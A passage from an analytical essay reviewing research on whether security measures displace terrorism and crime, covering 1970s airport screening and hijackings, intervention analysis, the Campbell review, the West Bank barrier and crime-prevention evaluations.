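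One of the three was a requirement for armed police at every passenger checkpoint. A court challenge delayed it, and Davis dates its start to 16 February. The police were there partly because hijackers in Houston had shot their way onto an aircraft the previous October, which a metal detector could not have prevented. It makes sense to treat the police and the detectors as parts of the same checkpoint.

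The agreement between the United States and Cuba is a more serious complication, because it could have reduced hijackings without any checkpoints. It took effect on 15 February 1973 and was published in the United Nations Treaty Series as *Exchange of notes constituting an agreement relating to hijacking of aircraft* (1974). Each country had to send hijackers back or put them on trial, and return the aircraft and any ransom. Courts could show leniency to people who had fled political persecution and were in imminent danger of death, provided they had not extorted money or injured anyone.

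Landes doubted that the agreement explained much of the fall in hijackings, since by 1972 only a quarter of hijackers were trying to reach Cuba. Even if the agreement caused the entire rise in the capture rate after 1972, screening would still have prevented about 21 to 41 hijackings by his figures.

Later events suggest that the agreement, or at least Cuban cooperation, mattered. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Message From the Department of State to the Swiss Embassy in Havana*, the Cuban prime minister denounced the agreement in October 1976. Ending it required six months' notice, so it would have lapsed in the spring of 1977. US airports continued to screen passengers, but Dugan and colleagues count 20 hijackings from US airports in 1980. The Christian Science Monitor's *Cuba slams door on refugee-skyjackers* reported that about two dozen people had hijacked aircraft to Cuba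 by September of that year. Many were thought to be recent Cuban refugees who wanted to go home.

Some hijackers used weapons that a metal detector could not find. Aviation Safety Network's *Unlawful Interference Boeing 727, Wednesday 17 September 1980* describes two passengers on a Delta flight from Atlanta who threatened to start a fire with cigarette lighters and bottles of what appeared to be gasoline. This is displacement from one method of hijacking to another. That month, Cuba sent back two hijackers of a Delta flight from Atlanta, whom an American judge sentenced to 40 years, the Los Angeles Times reported.

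It is hard to say how much the end of the agreement contributed to the revival. Hijackings did not reach this level until about three years after the agreement lapsed, and the refugees had a motive that few people in the United States had in 1977. But the episode shows that checkpoints alone could not keep hijackings at their 1973 level.

Sentences had also become longer, although Congress had not changed the penalties since 1961. Hijackers sentenced between 1972 and 1974 received almost 30 years on average. Yet Minor's count of attempts rose slightly in 1972, even as captures and sentence lengths increased, and he concluded that deterrence had no detectable effect before 1973. Landes's regressions imply instead that there would have been even more hijackings in 1972 if fewer hijackers had been caught, and the yearly counts are consistent with both views.

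Robert Chauncey's *Deterrence* (1975) examined five policies against hijacking. According to Dugan and colleagues' summary, hijacking attempts fell only after the two policies that made capture more certain, and fell most after the 1973 screening order. Neither Chauncey nor Minor ran formal statistical tests.

Hijackings fell sharply, and the new measures caused much of the fall. For a study of displacement, that matters more than which measures were responsible. Metal detectors, police, prison sentences and the loss of a refuge all made hijacking riskier, and any of them could have led hijackers to try something else.

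### The cost of preventing a hijacking

Landes estimates that screening added $194 million to security costs from 1973 to 1976, in 1974 dollars, after deducting savings on air marshals and other security staff. That is $3.2 million to $4.7 million per hijacking prevented, or up to $9.3 million if the agreement with Cuba caused the higher capture rate. These figures exclude the time passengers spent in queues.

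Screening cost only about 26 cents per passenger, but hijackings were so rare that few passengers would have benefited. Landes calculates that screening was worth the money only if the harm to the average hijacking victim was equivalent to a loss of $77,000 to $219,000.

In these calculations, every hijacking prevented counts as a net gain. If equally harmful attacks replaced half of the prevented hijackings (a displacement ratio of 0.5), the cost of each attack avoided would double to about $6.5–9.5 million.

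## Did other attacks rise when hijackings fell?

Landes used a forecast to estimate how many hijackings airport screening prevented. Between 1988 and 1993, the economists Jon Cauley, Eric Im, Walter Enders and Todd Sandler tried to estimate how many attacks of other kinds screening caused.

They used Edward Mickolus's chronologies of terrorist incidents, which later became a database called ITERATE. According to Bocchino, ITERATE relies on news reports, especially a US government digest of hundreds of newspapers worldwide. It covers only transnational incidents, which involve more than one country, so it would omit an Italian group's kidnapping of an Italian businessman in Milan. Hijackings make news everywhere, but foreign newspapers can easily miss a kidnapping or a bomb threat. Counts of other attacks are therefore probably less complete, and they could rise simply because coverage improved.

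### Intervention analysis

All four economists used intervention analysis, which estimates how a count of events changed after a dated policy. Hays (2024), in *Time Series Analysis*, a set of lecture slides, gives metal detectors and hijackings as an example. In its simplest form the equation is

count = a + b × (last quarter's count) + c × policy + error.

"Policy" is 0 in every quarter before the measure starts and 1 from then on. The coefficient b shows how strongly a quarter with many attacks tends to lead to another, and c is the immediate effect of the policy.

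If the constant a is 5 and b, the fraction of the previous quarter's count that carries over, is 0.5, hijackings average 10 a quarter, because 5 plus half of 10 is 10. If a checkpoint then has an immediate effect, c, of −3, the expected count falls to 5 + 5 − 3 = 7 in the first quarter and 5 + 3.5 − 3 = 5.5 in the second, and eventually settles at 4. The long-run fall of 6 is twice the immediate fall, because a lower count in one quarter lowers the expected count in the next. In general, the long-run effect is c ÷ (1 − b).

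For a single event, such as a bombing raid, the "policy" variable equals 1 in only one quarter. If a raid provokes 4 extra attacks in that quarter, the expected count rises from 10 to 14, then falls to 12, then 11, and gradually returns to 10.

The coefficient c measures the change in the count at a given date, which is the effect of the policy only if nothing else altered the count at about the same time. Airport screening also had no single start date. The National Academies note that in September 1970 President Nixon ordered airlines to put surveillance equipment in US airports. A February 1972 rule required airlines to screen every passenger, though a behavioural profile was enough. Many foreign airports got metal detectors only after 1973. Some of the "before" period therefore had screening and some of the "after" period did not, which probably makes the estimated effect on hijackings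 too small.

### Several kinds of attack at once

An analyst could fit this equation to hijackings, then fit it again to kidnappings. A vector autoregression does both together and lets each kind of attack depend on the recent history of the other. With two kinds, the equations are

hijackings = a₁ + b₁₁ × (last quarter's hijackings) + b₁₂ × (last quarter's kidnappings) + c₁ × policy + error

kidnappings = a₂ + b₂₁ × (last quarter's hijackings) + b₂₂ × (last quarter's kidnappings) + c₂ × policy + error.

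Displacement can appear in two coefficients. If c₂ is positive, kidnappings rise as soon as the checkpoints open. If b₂₁ is negative, kidnappings rise gradually, because they tend to be higher in the quarter after one with few hijackings.

To see the gradual kind, we can keep the hijacking numbers from the last example and leave b₁₂ at 0. For kidnappings, we set a₂ to 7.5, b₂₁ to −0.25, b₂₂ to 0.5 and c₂ to 0, so the checkpoint has no direct effect on them.

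| Quarter | Hijackings | Kidnappings |
|---|---|---|
| Before the checkpoint | 10 | 10 |
| First | 7 | 10 |
| Second | 5.5 | 10.75 |
| Third | 4.75 | 11.5 |
| Long run | 4 | 13 |

Hijackings end up 6 lower and kidnappings 3 higher, a displacement ratio of 0.5. Someone who checked after one quarter would have found no displacement.

The method needs a lot of data. Each equation has twelve coefficients if it covers five kinds of attack, with one past quarter of each, and six policies. Quarterly counts from 1968 to 1988 give about 84 observations, only 20 of them from before 1973.

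### Fewer hijackings, more kidnappings

In *Intervention Policy Analysis of Skyjackings and Other Terrorist Incidents*, Cauley and Im (1988) used monthly incident counts from 1968 to 1979 to test the effects of the airport screening introduced in 1973, the extra security at embassies from 1976, and a 1977 United Nations convention on crimes against diplomats. They analysed hijackings separately from other incidents, such as sieges and attacks on diplomats, and argued that screening may have shifted terrorism from hijackings to these other incidents.

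Sandler, Enders and Cauley (1990), in *UN conventions, technology and retaliation in the fight against terrorism*, extended the data to 1988 and also found that metal detectors reduced hijackings but increased other kinds of hostage-taking. International agreements had no discernible effect. Governments had been condemning hijacking for three years, including in United Nations resolutions in 1969 and 1970, but hijackings did not fall until airports also had detectors. This makes it more likely that the detectors helped reduce hijackings.

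*The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) used vector autoregression to test six policies. It found that hijackings and diplomatic incidents fell, but kidnappings, sieges and assassinations rose.

Enders's later claim of a one-for-one switch implies that the detectors left the total number of terrorist incidents unchanged.

The rise in kidnappings and sieges fits the theory well, since both offer much the same rewards as hijacking. The rise in assassinations fits less well, because an assassination leaves no hostage to exchange. All three would also have risen if terrorism in general was growing for reasons unrelated to airports.

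### From embassies to their staff

The United States strengthened its embassies during the same period. Enders and Sandler found that in the long run this reduced sieges but increased assassinations. Bocchino explains that as the buildings became harder to attack, terrorists targeted embassy staff outside the grounds.

In *Assessing the impact of terrorist-thwarting policies*, Enders, Cauley and Sandler (1990) concluded that the spending protected US embassies but also put other countries' diplomats at somewhat greater risk.

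This is more convincing evidence of substitution than the airport results. A group that wants to attack American diplomats can act on the same motive at the embassy or on the road to it, whereas a man who hijacks a plane to get to Cuba has no similar reason to kidnap an ambassador. The attackers' reasoning is on record in at least one case, which START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, cites from the political scientist Matthew Kroenig. In 2003 an al-Qaeda cell in Turkey gave up a plan to attack the US embassy because of its defences, and attacked a less protected British consulate instead. One case shows that such switches happen, but not that they are common.

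According to the US National Science Foundation, which funded some of this research, Sandler thinks that attacking people instead of buildings may have meant fewer incidents but more human harm. If so, this was malign displacement, even if the displacement ratio was below 1.

### Threats and hoaxes after the Libya raid

The American bombing of Libya in 1986 changed the mix of terrorist attacks, even though it did not harden any target. Sandler and colleagues found that after an initial surge in terrorism, incidents that use substantial resources underwent a sustained drop. During the drop, terrorists made more threats and staged more hoaxes, which need little more than a telephone.

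The surge may explain the change. Enders and Sandler argue that groups cannot sustain a high level of attacks because they use up their weapons, money and people, and then need a quieter period to rebuild. A group that had used up these resources in the months after the raid could still make threats.

Sandler and colleagues conclude that the raid did not curb terrorism, but that depends partly on how one counts incidents. A hoax frightens people and can empty an airport, but it doesn't kill anyone. If a group replaces ten bombings with ten hoaxes, the number of incidents stays the same and the public is much better off. This would be benign displacement, although the initial surge has to be weighed against it.

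Henry Prunckun and Philip Mohr suggested in 1997 that the raid may have deterred attacks on US targets in the long term. But when Enders and Sandler considered the raid together with two US anti-terrorism laws of 1984, they found no noticeable long-term effect on attacks against US interests.

### Combining the studies

The most thorough attempt to put these results together is Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006), in *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies*. They wrote it for the Campbell Collaboration, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of social programmes. They located more than 20,000 publications on terrorism, of which 354 gave any hint of an evaluation. Only seven evaluated a counterterrorism measure with what they considered a moderately rigorous method. (Three more were rigorous enough but concerned medicine, including a treatment for nerve-agent poisoning tested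 on monkeys.)

The seven contained 86 separate findings. Lum and colleagues averaged them by type of policy, giving more weight to precise estimates:

| Policy | Attacks counted | Average change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport screening | Hijackings | −6.25 | −8.79 to −3.14 |
| Airport screening | Other attacks | +6.75 | 3.68 to 9.82 |
| Airport screening | All findings together | −0.96 | −2.91 to 1.00 |
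| Protecting embassies and diplomats | All findings together | −0.45 | −2.17 to 1.27 |
| Libya raid, short run | All findings together | +15.33 | 3.46 to 27.2 |

(The interval for hijackings should be centred on −6.25 and is not. An upper end of −3.71 would fit, so this may be a misprint.)

The table's estimates are consistent with Enders's claim but imprecise. The displacement ratio is 1.08 (6.75 divided by 6.25), and the combined effect of airport screening is too close to zero to be statistically significant. Even if the two averages were independent and otherwise sound, their margins of error would allow a ratio anywhere from about 0.5 to 2.

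Dividing these averages also doesn't give a displacement ratio, because 6.75 is the average rise per finding, and different findings concern different kinds of attack. Suppose hijackings fall by 6 a quarter while kidnappings, sieges and assassinations each rise by 4. That is 12 extra attacks for 6 prevented, a ratio of 2. But the average rise is 4, so dividing the averages gives 0.67, which makes the policy look like a success. The averages can also overstate displacement, because some findings concern incidents in which people died or were wounded, and these may be the same incidents that are counted as bombings or assassinations in another finding.

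For the same reason, the −0.96 doesn't estimate the net change in terrorism. It averages findings about hijackings with findings about other attacks, so it would have been different if the economists had happened to report more results about one or the other. The embassy average has the same problem. Enders and Sandler found that sieges went down and assassinations went up, so an average close to zero is compatible with a large effect on both.

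It is also unclear what period the numbers refer to. Cauley and Im counted attacks by month, while the other airport studies counted them by quarter. Lum and colleagues averaged the results without converting them, so a fall of 2 a month, which is 6 a quarter, went into the average as 2.

Lum and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They say their averages are "for illustrative purposes only", warn that many of the findings are not independent of one another, and report that the findings differ by far more than chance would explain, even within a single type of policy. The lack of independence is severe for airports. Of the 16 rows in their chart of airport results, 15 come from papers by Cauley, Enders or Sandler, all based on the Mickolus chronologies. The other comes from Landes, who looked only at hijackings. All the evidence in the review that other attacks rose therefore comes from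 one small circle of economists using one source of data, so several papers that agree are only slightly stronger evidence than one.

CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime prevention methods, uses the Campbell review to rate airport hardening as "promising" for reducing hijackings. The website mentions the rise in other attacks but doesn't factor it into the rating. It also cautions that results from the period studied may not apply to airport security today.

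### What else was happening in 1973?

The estimates show that other attacks were more frequent after January 1973 than before. We have to assume that this increase would not have happened without the checkpoints to call it displacement.

There is good reason to doubt this. In September 1972, four months before the screening order, Palestinian gunmen took Israeli athletes hostage at the Munich Olympics, and the athletes were killed. Israel retaliated with military force. Another of the seven studies examined this retaliation and five others, and Lum and colleagues report that such retaliation seems to have increased attacks on Israel. So a conflict that produced many transnational attacks was escalating at about the time the detectors arrived. Munich was also a hostage siege, one of the methods terrorists supposedly turned to because they could no longer hijack planes, but it happened before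 the screening order.

The long "after" period causes another difficulty. In the equation, "policy" stays at 1 from 1973 until the data end, so the comparison is between five years of attacks and sixteen. Militias in Lebanon kidnapped dozens of foreigners in the 1980s. Unless something else in the model accounts for those kidnappings, they raise the later average, and the estimated effect of metal detectors installed a decade earlier will include them.

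Cycles in terrorism can mislead analysts in a similar way. Enders and Sandler also find that terrorism rises and falls as groups copy one another, fight back and forth with governments and run out of resources. Hijackings were near a peak when the order came and would probably have fallen somewhat anyway. If kidnappings were near a low point, they would have risen. An analyst comparing the two would see substitution even if no group had changed its plans.

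Economists can partly test whether checkpoints caused the rise in kidnappings. If checkpoints did, kidnappings should start to increase soon after January 1973 and not before, and they should increase most among groups that had depended on airports with new detectors. Airports abroad that got detectors later would be especially useful, because each installation date gives another chance to see whether kidnappings follow.

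### Did the hijackers become kidnappers?

A more basic problem is that the people who stopped hijacking planes may not have carried out the other attacks.

Few hijackers of US aircraft belonged to terrorist groups. The average fall in the Campbell review was 6.25 hijackings, or about 25 a year if this is roughly a quarterly figure. Dugan and colleagues counted 123 terrorist hijackings worldwide up to 1985. Even if all of these had taken place between 1968 and 1972, they would have come to about 25 a year, so terrorists would have had to stop hijacking altogether to account for the whole fall. In fact they continued for years afterwards. Unless the two sets of researchers defined terrorists very differently, other people must account for most of the prevented hijackings.

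Those hijackers had little reason to switch to the kinds of attack that increased. Shooting a diplomat would not help someone who wanted to live in Cuba. Someone who wanted a ransom might well kidnap a banker instead, but ITERATE covers only transnational terrorism, so it would leave out an American who kidnapped an American banker for money. The data would therefore miss the most plausible kind of displacement among ordinary hijackers. They would also include attacks by groups that may never have intended to hijack anything.

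Terrorist groups could still have switched to other kinds of attack. If they had been hijacking 12 planes a year, and the 1973 measures reduced this by 47 per cent (an uncertain estimate by Dugan and colleagues), the measures would have prevented five or six terrorist hijackings a year, or about 1.4 a quarter. If the whole rise of 6.75 other attacks a quarter was displacement, each prevented hijacking led to almost five new attacks. This is possible, since an assassination can take less planning than a hijacking, but it is far from the one-for-one exchange that Enders describes. It seems more likely that some groups switched and that most of the rise had other causes.

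A better way to find out is to follow the groups themselves. Criminologists used the Global Terrorism Database, a record of attacks since 1970, to study terrorist groups that had attacked aviation before airports installed metal detectors. They asked whether the groups changed their methods, types of target or weapons. The results were a complicated mixture of displacement, in which other kinds of attack become more common, and diffusion, in which other kinds also decline. Substitution alone is hard to reconcile with these results because it gives no reason for any alternative to decline.

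Some of these declines could mean that the methods were complements, or that the detectors discouraged groups from other attacks as well as hijackings. But a group that broke up in the mid-1970s for unrelated reasons would also carry out fewer attacks of every kind, which would look like diffusion in the figures. The database also covers only three years before the screening order, which is little time to establish what each group would normally have done.

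## Have terrorists shifted to other countries and softer targets?

After September 2001, rich countries spent heavily on security at home, and many of the attacks that made headlines over the next few years were in poorer countries, such as Indonesia, Kenya, Morocco and Pakistan. Western security seemed to have pushed terrorism elsewhere. In *Distribution of Transnational Terrorism Among Countries by Income Classes and Geography*, Enders and Sandler (2005) tested whether it had, using intervention analysis, the method they had earlier used to study the effect of metal detectors.

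### From rich countries to poor ones

They took about 12,500 transnational incidents from ITERATE, covering 1968 to 2003, and sorted them by the income of the country where each one started. In 2000 the World Bank classed a country as low-income if annual income per person was $755 or less, and as high-income if it was above $9,265. The table leaves out the quarter of the September 2001 attacks and compares the nine quarters before it with the nine after.

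| Average incidents per quarter | Low-income countries | Middle-income | High-income |
|---|---|---|---|
| All incidents, before | 33.1 | 3.7 | 5.6 |
| All incidents, after | 26.3 | 7.3 | 12.9 |
| With American casualties, before | 1.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| With American casualties, after | 6.7 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

Incidents more than doubled in rich countries and fell by a fifth in poor ones, the opposite of what displacement would produce. Enders and Sandler also found no general move from rich countries to poor ones in regressions that allowed for the spread of fundamentalist terrorism from late 1979 and for the end of the Cold War. A second version, which compared the 31 richest countries with all the others, gave the same result.

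Enders and Sandler make an exception for attacks that killed or injured Americans. They estimate a lasting rise of 4.6 a quarter worldwide, of which 3.5 were in poor countries. But this is weak evidence that attacks moved from rich countries, because rich countries had seen only about two such attacks in the nine quarters before September 2001, and the number there rose as well. The share in poor countries rose only from 70 to 71 per cent. Western security may still have prevented al-Qaeda attacks in the United States and led the group to attack Americans abroad instead. The counts don't include prevented attacks, so we can't calculate a displacement ratio from them.

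The evidence looks stronger when Enders and Sandler sort the incidents by region. Attacks on American people or property rose from 1.3 to 7.6 per quarter in the Middle East and from 2.0 to 7.6 in Asia, but fell from 9.2 to 3.3 in the Western Hemisphere. Enders and Sandler think this strongly suggests that terrorists responded to better security in the United States by attacking Americans in the Middle East.

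Their figures by country income make this doubtful. Before September 2001, high-income countries together had only 1.8 attacks a quarter on US targets. At least 7.4 of the 9.2 in the Western Hemisphere must therefore have happened outside the United States and Canada, in countries that American homeland security did not protect. Most of the fall in attacks also happened in those countries.

There were also more Americans to attack in the Middle East and Asia after the invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq. ITERATE leaves out attacks on occupying forces but includes the kidnapping of foreign workers in Iraq.

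The analysis could not separate security from these other changes. Enders and Sandler had no figures for security spending in most countries, so their model contains only variables for the date. Those variables also pick up any effects of the American "war on terror".

The estimated change also depends on the baseline. Worldwide, incidents rose from 42 to 47 a quarter between the two nine-quarter periods, but the regression gives a long-run fall of about 18 because it compares the later period with the whole decade after the Cold War, when the average was 66. Most of the decline happened before September 2001.

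Later studies also find that terrorism became more concentrated in the Middle East and South Asia, but they suggest a different cause. Gaibulloev and Sandler found that the Middle East and North Africa accounted for 18 per cent of the bases of terrorist groups founded before 2002 and 38 per cent of the bases of those founded from 2002 to 2006. Of 52 religious fundamentalist groups that appeared between 2001 and 2006, 23 emerged in Iraq after the invasion. Because groups prefer to attack close to their bases, new groups that form around a war can change where terrorism happens even if no older group changes its plans. Gleditsch and colleagues likewise find that the worldwide rise in terrorism began in the mid-2000s, at about the time of large-scale violent resistance in Afghanistan and Iraq, and not in 2001.

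### From officials to private citizens

Protecting some people better may also lead attackers to target others instead. In *What Do Transnational Terrorists Target?*, Brandt and Sandler (2010) divided targets into officials, the military, businesses and private parties, and looked for dates when the rate of attacks on each type changed.

In intervention analysis, the researcher supplies the date of a possible change in attacks. Brandt and Sandler instead used a changepoint model, which estimates the dates of changes from the attack counts. If attacks on officials averaged 20 a quarter for several years and then 12, the model would estimate when the drop happened. This stops researchers from choosing whichever date suits their theory, but they still have to decide what caused each change.

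Brandt and Sandler link changes in terrorists' targets to the rise of modern transnational terrorism, the use of technological barriers, the start of state sponsorship and the growing dominance of fundamentalist groups. Over time, private parties became the preferred target and authorities became better at stopping attacks on officials and the military, which fits the theory of substitution.

Brandt and Sandler give two reasons for the shift to private parties: other targets were better defended, and terrorists wanted to kill more people. Either would lead attackers to crowds of ordinary citizens, so we can't tell from the shift alone how much each contributed. Terrorists also came to prefer attacking people over property for all four types of target. Hardening could explain this for officials, whose buildings had become harder to attack, but it is a less likely explanation for private parties,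 who had presumably received much less protection.

Researchers might be able to separate the two causes by tracking individual groups, as criminologists did after airports installed metal detectors. If terrorists' aims had changed, newer groups should account for most of the rise.

Domestic terrorism has not followed the same pattern. According to HSToday, a US publication on homeland security, attacks on soldiers and police grew by nearly 800 per cent from 2011 to 2015. They then declined but still made up almost half of domestic terrorist attacks in 2018, the highest share since at least 1990. Soldiers and police are usually armed, so attackers do not always choose the softest target. The researchers who compiled these figures think the type of government a group is fighting partly explains this.

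### Fewer but deadlier attacks

In 2000, Enders and Sandler reported that the share of incidents causing death or injury had risen by 17 percentage points since the onset of fundamentalist terrorism, which they date to late 1979. They had also found that transnational terrorism declined after the Cold War. These findings suggest that attacks became rarer but more dangerous. This could happen if hardening targets prevented many small attacks but led to a few large ones.

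As a rough check, the coefficients in their 2005 study imply about 116 incidents a quarter in the 1980s, of which 31 caused casualties. From 1992 to mid-2001, the actual averages were 66 and 23. The share with casualties rose from about 27 to 34 per cent, a smaller increase than 17 points. It rose because incidents without casualties halved, while those with casualties fell by only about a quarter.

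Deaths could have risen even as harmful incidents became less common. Enders and Sandler cite an estimate that suicide attacks kill about thirteen people on average, compared with one for a typical terrorist incident.

Most of Enders and Sandler's explanations do not involve hardening. The collapse of communist governments removed some sponsors of terrorism, and European police arrested many left-wing terrorists, who had generally tried to limit casualties. Religious groups grew from 2 of the 64 active groups in 1980 to 25 of 58 in 1995. Hardening may also have contributed. Enders and Sandler (2001) point out in *Patterns of Transnational Terrorism, 1970-99* that attacks on US embassies usually injured nobody, whereas the assassinations that followed the fortification of embassies caused casualties. But the long-run figures do not separate this effect from the others.

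### Around the West Bank barrier

A physical barrier should make displacement easier to study, because researchers know where it is and when each part came into use. Israel began building its West Bank barrier in the second quarter of 2002, during the Palestinian uprising known as the Second Intifada, mainly to keep out suicide bombers. Most of it is a fence with sensors, ditches and patrol roads, but some stretches are concrete walls. People and goods cross at checkpoints. About 495 kilometres were in use by the end of 2009.

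In *The Situational Prevention of Terrorism*, Perry, Apel and colleagues used Israel Security Agency records of 17,706 attacks from the West Bank between 1999 and 2011. The Global Terrorism Database has only 1,236 for the same period, so the choice of source can greatly change the count. More than a third of the agency's cases were firebombings. Of the 17,706 attacks, 3,296 took place on the Israeli side of the barrier or its future route. The rest took place on the Palestinian side, mostly against Israelis there.

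Perry and colleagues found that when construction of the barrier began, attacks and deaths on the Israeli side each fell by about one standard deviation, a measure of how much the quarterly counts normally varied before construction. Suicide bombings had become rare by early 2005, when about half the barrier was finished, and there were none in the last years of the study.

As the barrier got longer, the reduction in deaths grew but the reduction in attacks disappeared. This was because attacks on the Israeli side of the stretch around Jerusalem rose by about 3.2 standard deviations in the long run. When Perry and colleagues left that stretch out, they found that attacks fell by 1.3 standard deviations at first and by 1.9 in the long run.

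They looked for displacement in several ways:

| Possible displacement | What happened |
|---|---|
| To the southernmost stretch, where Israel had not built the barrier | No increase |
| To Israeli targets on the Palestinian side | A substantial fall, except near Jerusalem, where attacks rose but deaths fell |
| To other weapons on the Israeli side | Shootings fell, while firebombs and assaults such as stabbings increased, especially near Jerusalem |

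Many Palestinians in Jerusalem live on the Israeli side of the barrier, so an attacker among them can use a kitchen knife and doesn't need to take a gun or a bomb through a checkpoint. Perry and colleagues call this "adaptation" instead of displacement, because they think the attackers were probably not the people who had organised suicide bombings. If the barrier caused the extra stabbings and firebombings, they are still displacement in the broad sense, though probably benign, because suicide bombings killed far more people per attack.

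There is also some direct evidence of substitution. According to the security agency, a leader of Islamic Jihad in Jenin admitted under interrogation that the barrier had forced him and a colleague to change their targets. He was speaking to captors who had an interest in showing that the barrier worked, but his account is unsurprising.

Perry and colleagues interpret the falls in unprotected places as diffusion of benefits. They suggest that the barrier let Israeli forces spend less effort on guarding the border and more on pursuing attackers inside the West Bank.

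These places are also the closest thing the study has to a comparison group. If attacks fell there because the uprising was weakening, attacks on the protected side would probably have fallen even without the barrier, which means it prevented fewer attacks than the estimates imply. It is hard to tell a general decline from a large diffusion of benefits in these data.

The timing makes this problem worse. Construction of the barrier began when attacks were at their peak, shortly after the Israeli army started a major offensive in which it reoccupied most of the main West Bank cities. Attacks started to fall before any section was in use. Perry and colleagues think attackers may have been responding to the construction work and the extra guards, but the offensive could explain the early fall equally well.

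Perry and colleagues give reasons to doubt some alternative explanations. Police numbers grew by only 14 per cent from 2000 to 2009, more slowly than the population, and most of the decline came before the truce of February 2005. We cannot tell from either fact how much the army's offensive contributed. The barrier very likely made suicide bombing harder, but how much of the overall decline it caused is uncertain.

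### When the checkpoints close

Nanes and Bachus (2021), in *Walls and Strategic Innovation in Violent Conflict*, separated the barrier's effect from slower changes in the conflict by studying days when Israel closed the checkpoints. Their data covered attacks in Israel and the Palestinian territories from 2000 to 2017.

Israel often closes checkpoints when it expects an attack, so simply comparing days with and without closures would be misleading. It also closes them on Israeli holidays, whose dates do not depend on that week's threat. Nanes and Bachus therefore used holidays as an instrumental variable, meaning something that changes the policy but should affect the outcome only through the policy. They estimate that a closure reduces the chance of at least one attack that day by 10.7 percentage points.

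This is better evidence that hardening itself had an effect, but it still depends on holidays not affecting attacks in other ways. Holidays could attract attackers because of their symbolism or crowds, and more police could be on duty.

While the checkpoints were open, attacks were most likely immediately after a closure, apparently because some attackers had waited for the checkpoints to reopen. This is displacement in time, and counting attacks only on closure days would miss it. The result may not apply to a permanent barrier, since waiting makes sense only if the checkpoint will soon reopen.

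Nanes and Bachus also found that a higher proportion of attacks during closures involved knives, cars or firebombs, and that attacks happened in different places. This could be substitution, but the proportion can also rise without anyone switching methods. Suppose there are normally six bombings and four stabbings, and closures prevent four of the bombings. Stabbings then rise from 40 to 67 per cent of attacks, although their number hasn't changed. Showing displacement would require an increase in the number of stabbings.

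Attackers can also take years to find a way past a barrier. Nassar (2025), in *(De)Constructing the Iron wall*, describes a cycle of Israeli fortification and Palestinian countermeasures around Gaza that culminated in Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023. Perry and colleagues left Gaza out of their study, so their results don't cover that barrier. But the case suggests that several quiet years don't prove attackers have given up.

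### Rivals and public opinion

Groups also change their tactics for reasons unrelated to security. Clauset, Heger and colleagues (2010), in *The Strategic Calculus of Terrorism*, combined data on attacks, countermeasures and public opinion in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. They found that Palestinian groups' behaviour depended partly on public support, competition with other groups and what they could gain without violence.

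A group might take up suicide bombing because a rival has gained supporters that way, then abandon the tactic when the public turns against it. If a new fence were built at about the same time, the fence would appear to have caused the change.

Clauset and colleagues also found that groups respond to countermeasures they expect. If a group switches methods a few months before a checkpoint opens, an analyst will count the new attacks in the "before" period and underestimate displacement. The relationships also changed over time, so an estimate from one phase of the conflict may be wrong for the next.

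Their results do not rule out substitution, since groups' choices depended partly on the countermeasures they expected. But the results do make it harder to attribute a change of tactics to hardening without data on the groups' rivals and supporters, and none of the worldwide studies of target choice seem to include such data.

### Does terrorism replace civil war?

Some writers believe terrorism has been replacing conventional civil war. If so, a fall in one kind of political violence could hide a rise in another. Gleditsch and colleagues tested the claim by combining the Global Terrorism Database with records of civil wars. They distinguish direct attacks on government forces from terrorism, in which attackers harm others to put pressure on the government.

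Terrorism did not increase noticeably in countries without a civil war after the mid-2000s, when the worldwide total rose sharply. It should have increased there if groups were turning to terrorism instead of war. Countries with civil wars have had more than half of all terrorist attacks in most years since the 1980s, and their share rose above 80 per cent after the invasion of Iraq. Terrorism was also far more common during civil wars than in the years before or after them.

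The data on individual groups are more mixed. Gleditsch and colleagues matched groups to their attacks for each year up to 2011. In about 45 per cent of cases, a group fought a war that year without any recorded terrorist attacks, and in almost 20 per cent it carried out terrorist attacks but did not fight a war. In the remaining third or so, it did both, and more fighting usually went with more terrorism.

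Gleditsch and colleagues think terrorism and war increasingly complement each other, but they concede that a more intense conflict could simply produce more of both. Showing that they are complements would require evidence that terrorist attacks make a group's conventional attacks more effective, or the reverse. The two are also hard to tell apart in the data, since a bomb at an army checkpoint near a market could count as either.

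Gleditsch and colleagues suggest that terrorism within civil wars also rose because rebels became weaker. Before 1999, the median ratio of rebel to government troops was almost 3.5 times higher than after 2000. Weaker rebels tend to use more terrorism, perhaps because they cannot win many battles. Using estimates from earlier wars, Gleditsch and colleagues calculate that this change would have added about 300 terrorist attacks between 2000 and 2011, which is only part of the actual increase.

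This is closer to substitution, because a group that cannot defeat an army may attack civilians instead. But the study does not test a particular defensive measure, so it does not show whether hardening military targets caused the change. The fall in terrorism after civil wars is also not evidence against the idea that hardening targets displaces attacks. A peace settlement or a defeat can remove a group's reasons for fighting or its ability to fight, while a group that meets a better-defended target may still have both.

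## How often does ordinary crime move when it is blocked?

Terrorist attacks are so rare that researchers mostly have to compare the years before a measure with the years after it. Theft, burglary and online crime are common enough for better tests. Researchers can compare similar places over the same months or follow customers from one illegal market to the next. In one case, they randomly chose which streets would get more police.

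### Reviews of crime prevention

The 102 evaluations in Guerette's guide concern situational crime prevention, which is roughly the criminologists' term for hardening. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed them and concluded that displacement is the exception. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, which is part of the same guide, breaks their results down by what the offender might have changed:

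| Possible change | Checks | Found displacement | Found diffusion of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

The totals for displacement and diffusion are nearly equal only because almost half the checks were for movement to another place, and diffusion was more common in those. In the other 300 checks, displacement appeared in 28 per cent and diffusion in 17 per cent. Switching from one AI model to another is a change of tools, so it is closest to a change of method, which only 49 checks covered.

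These percentages are not displacement ratios, because they count a small shift in crime the same as a large one. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers read each check and recorded only whether it contained evidence "consistent with" displacement. Thirteen of the studies had enough data to compare the crime that moved nearby with the crime prevented. In those studies, less crime moved than was prevented on average, so the displacement ratio was below 1.

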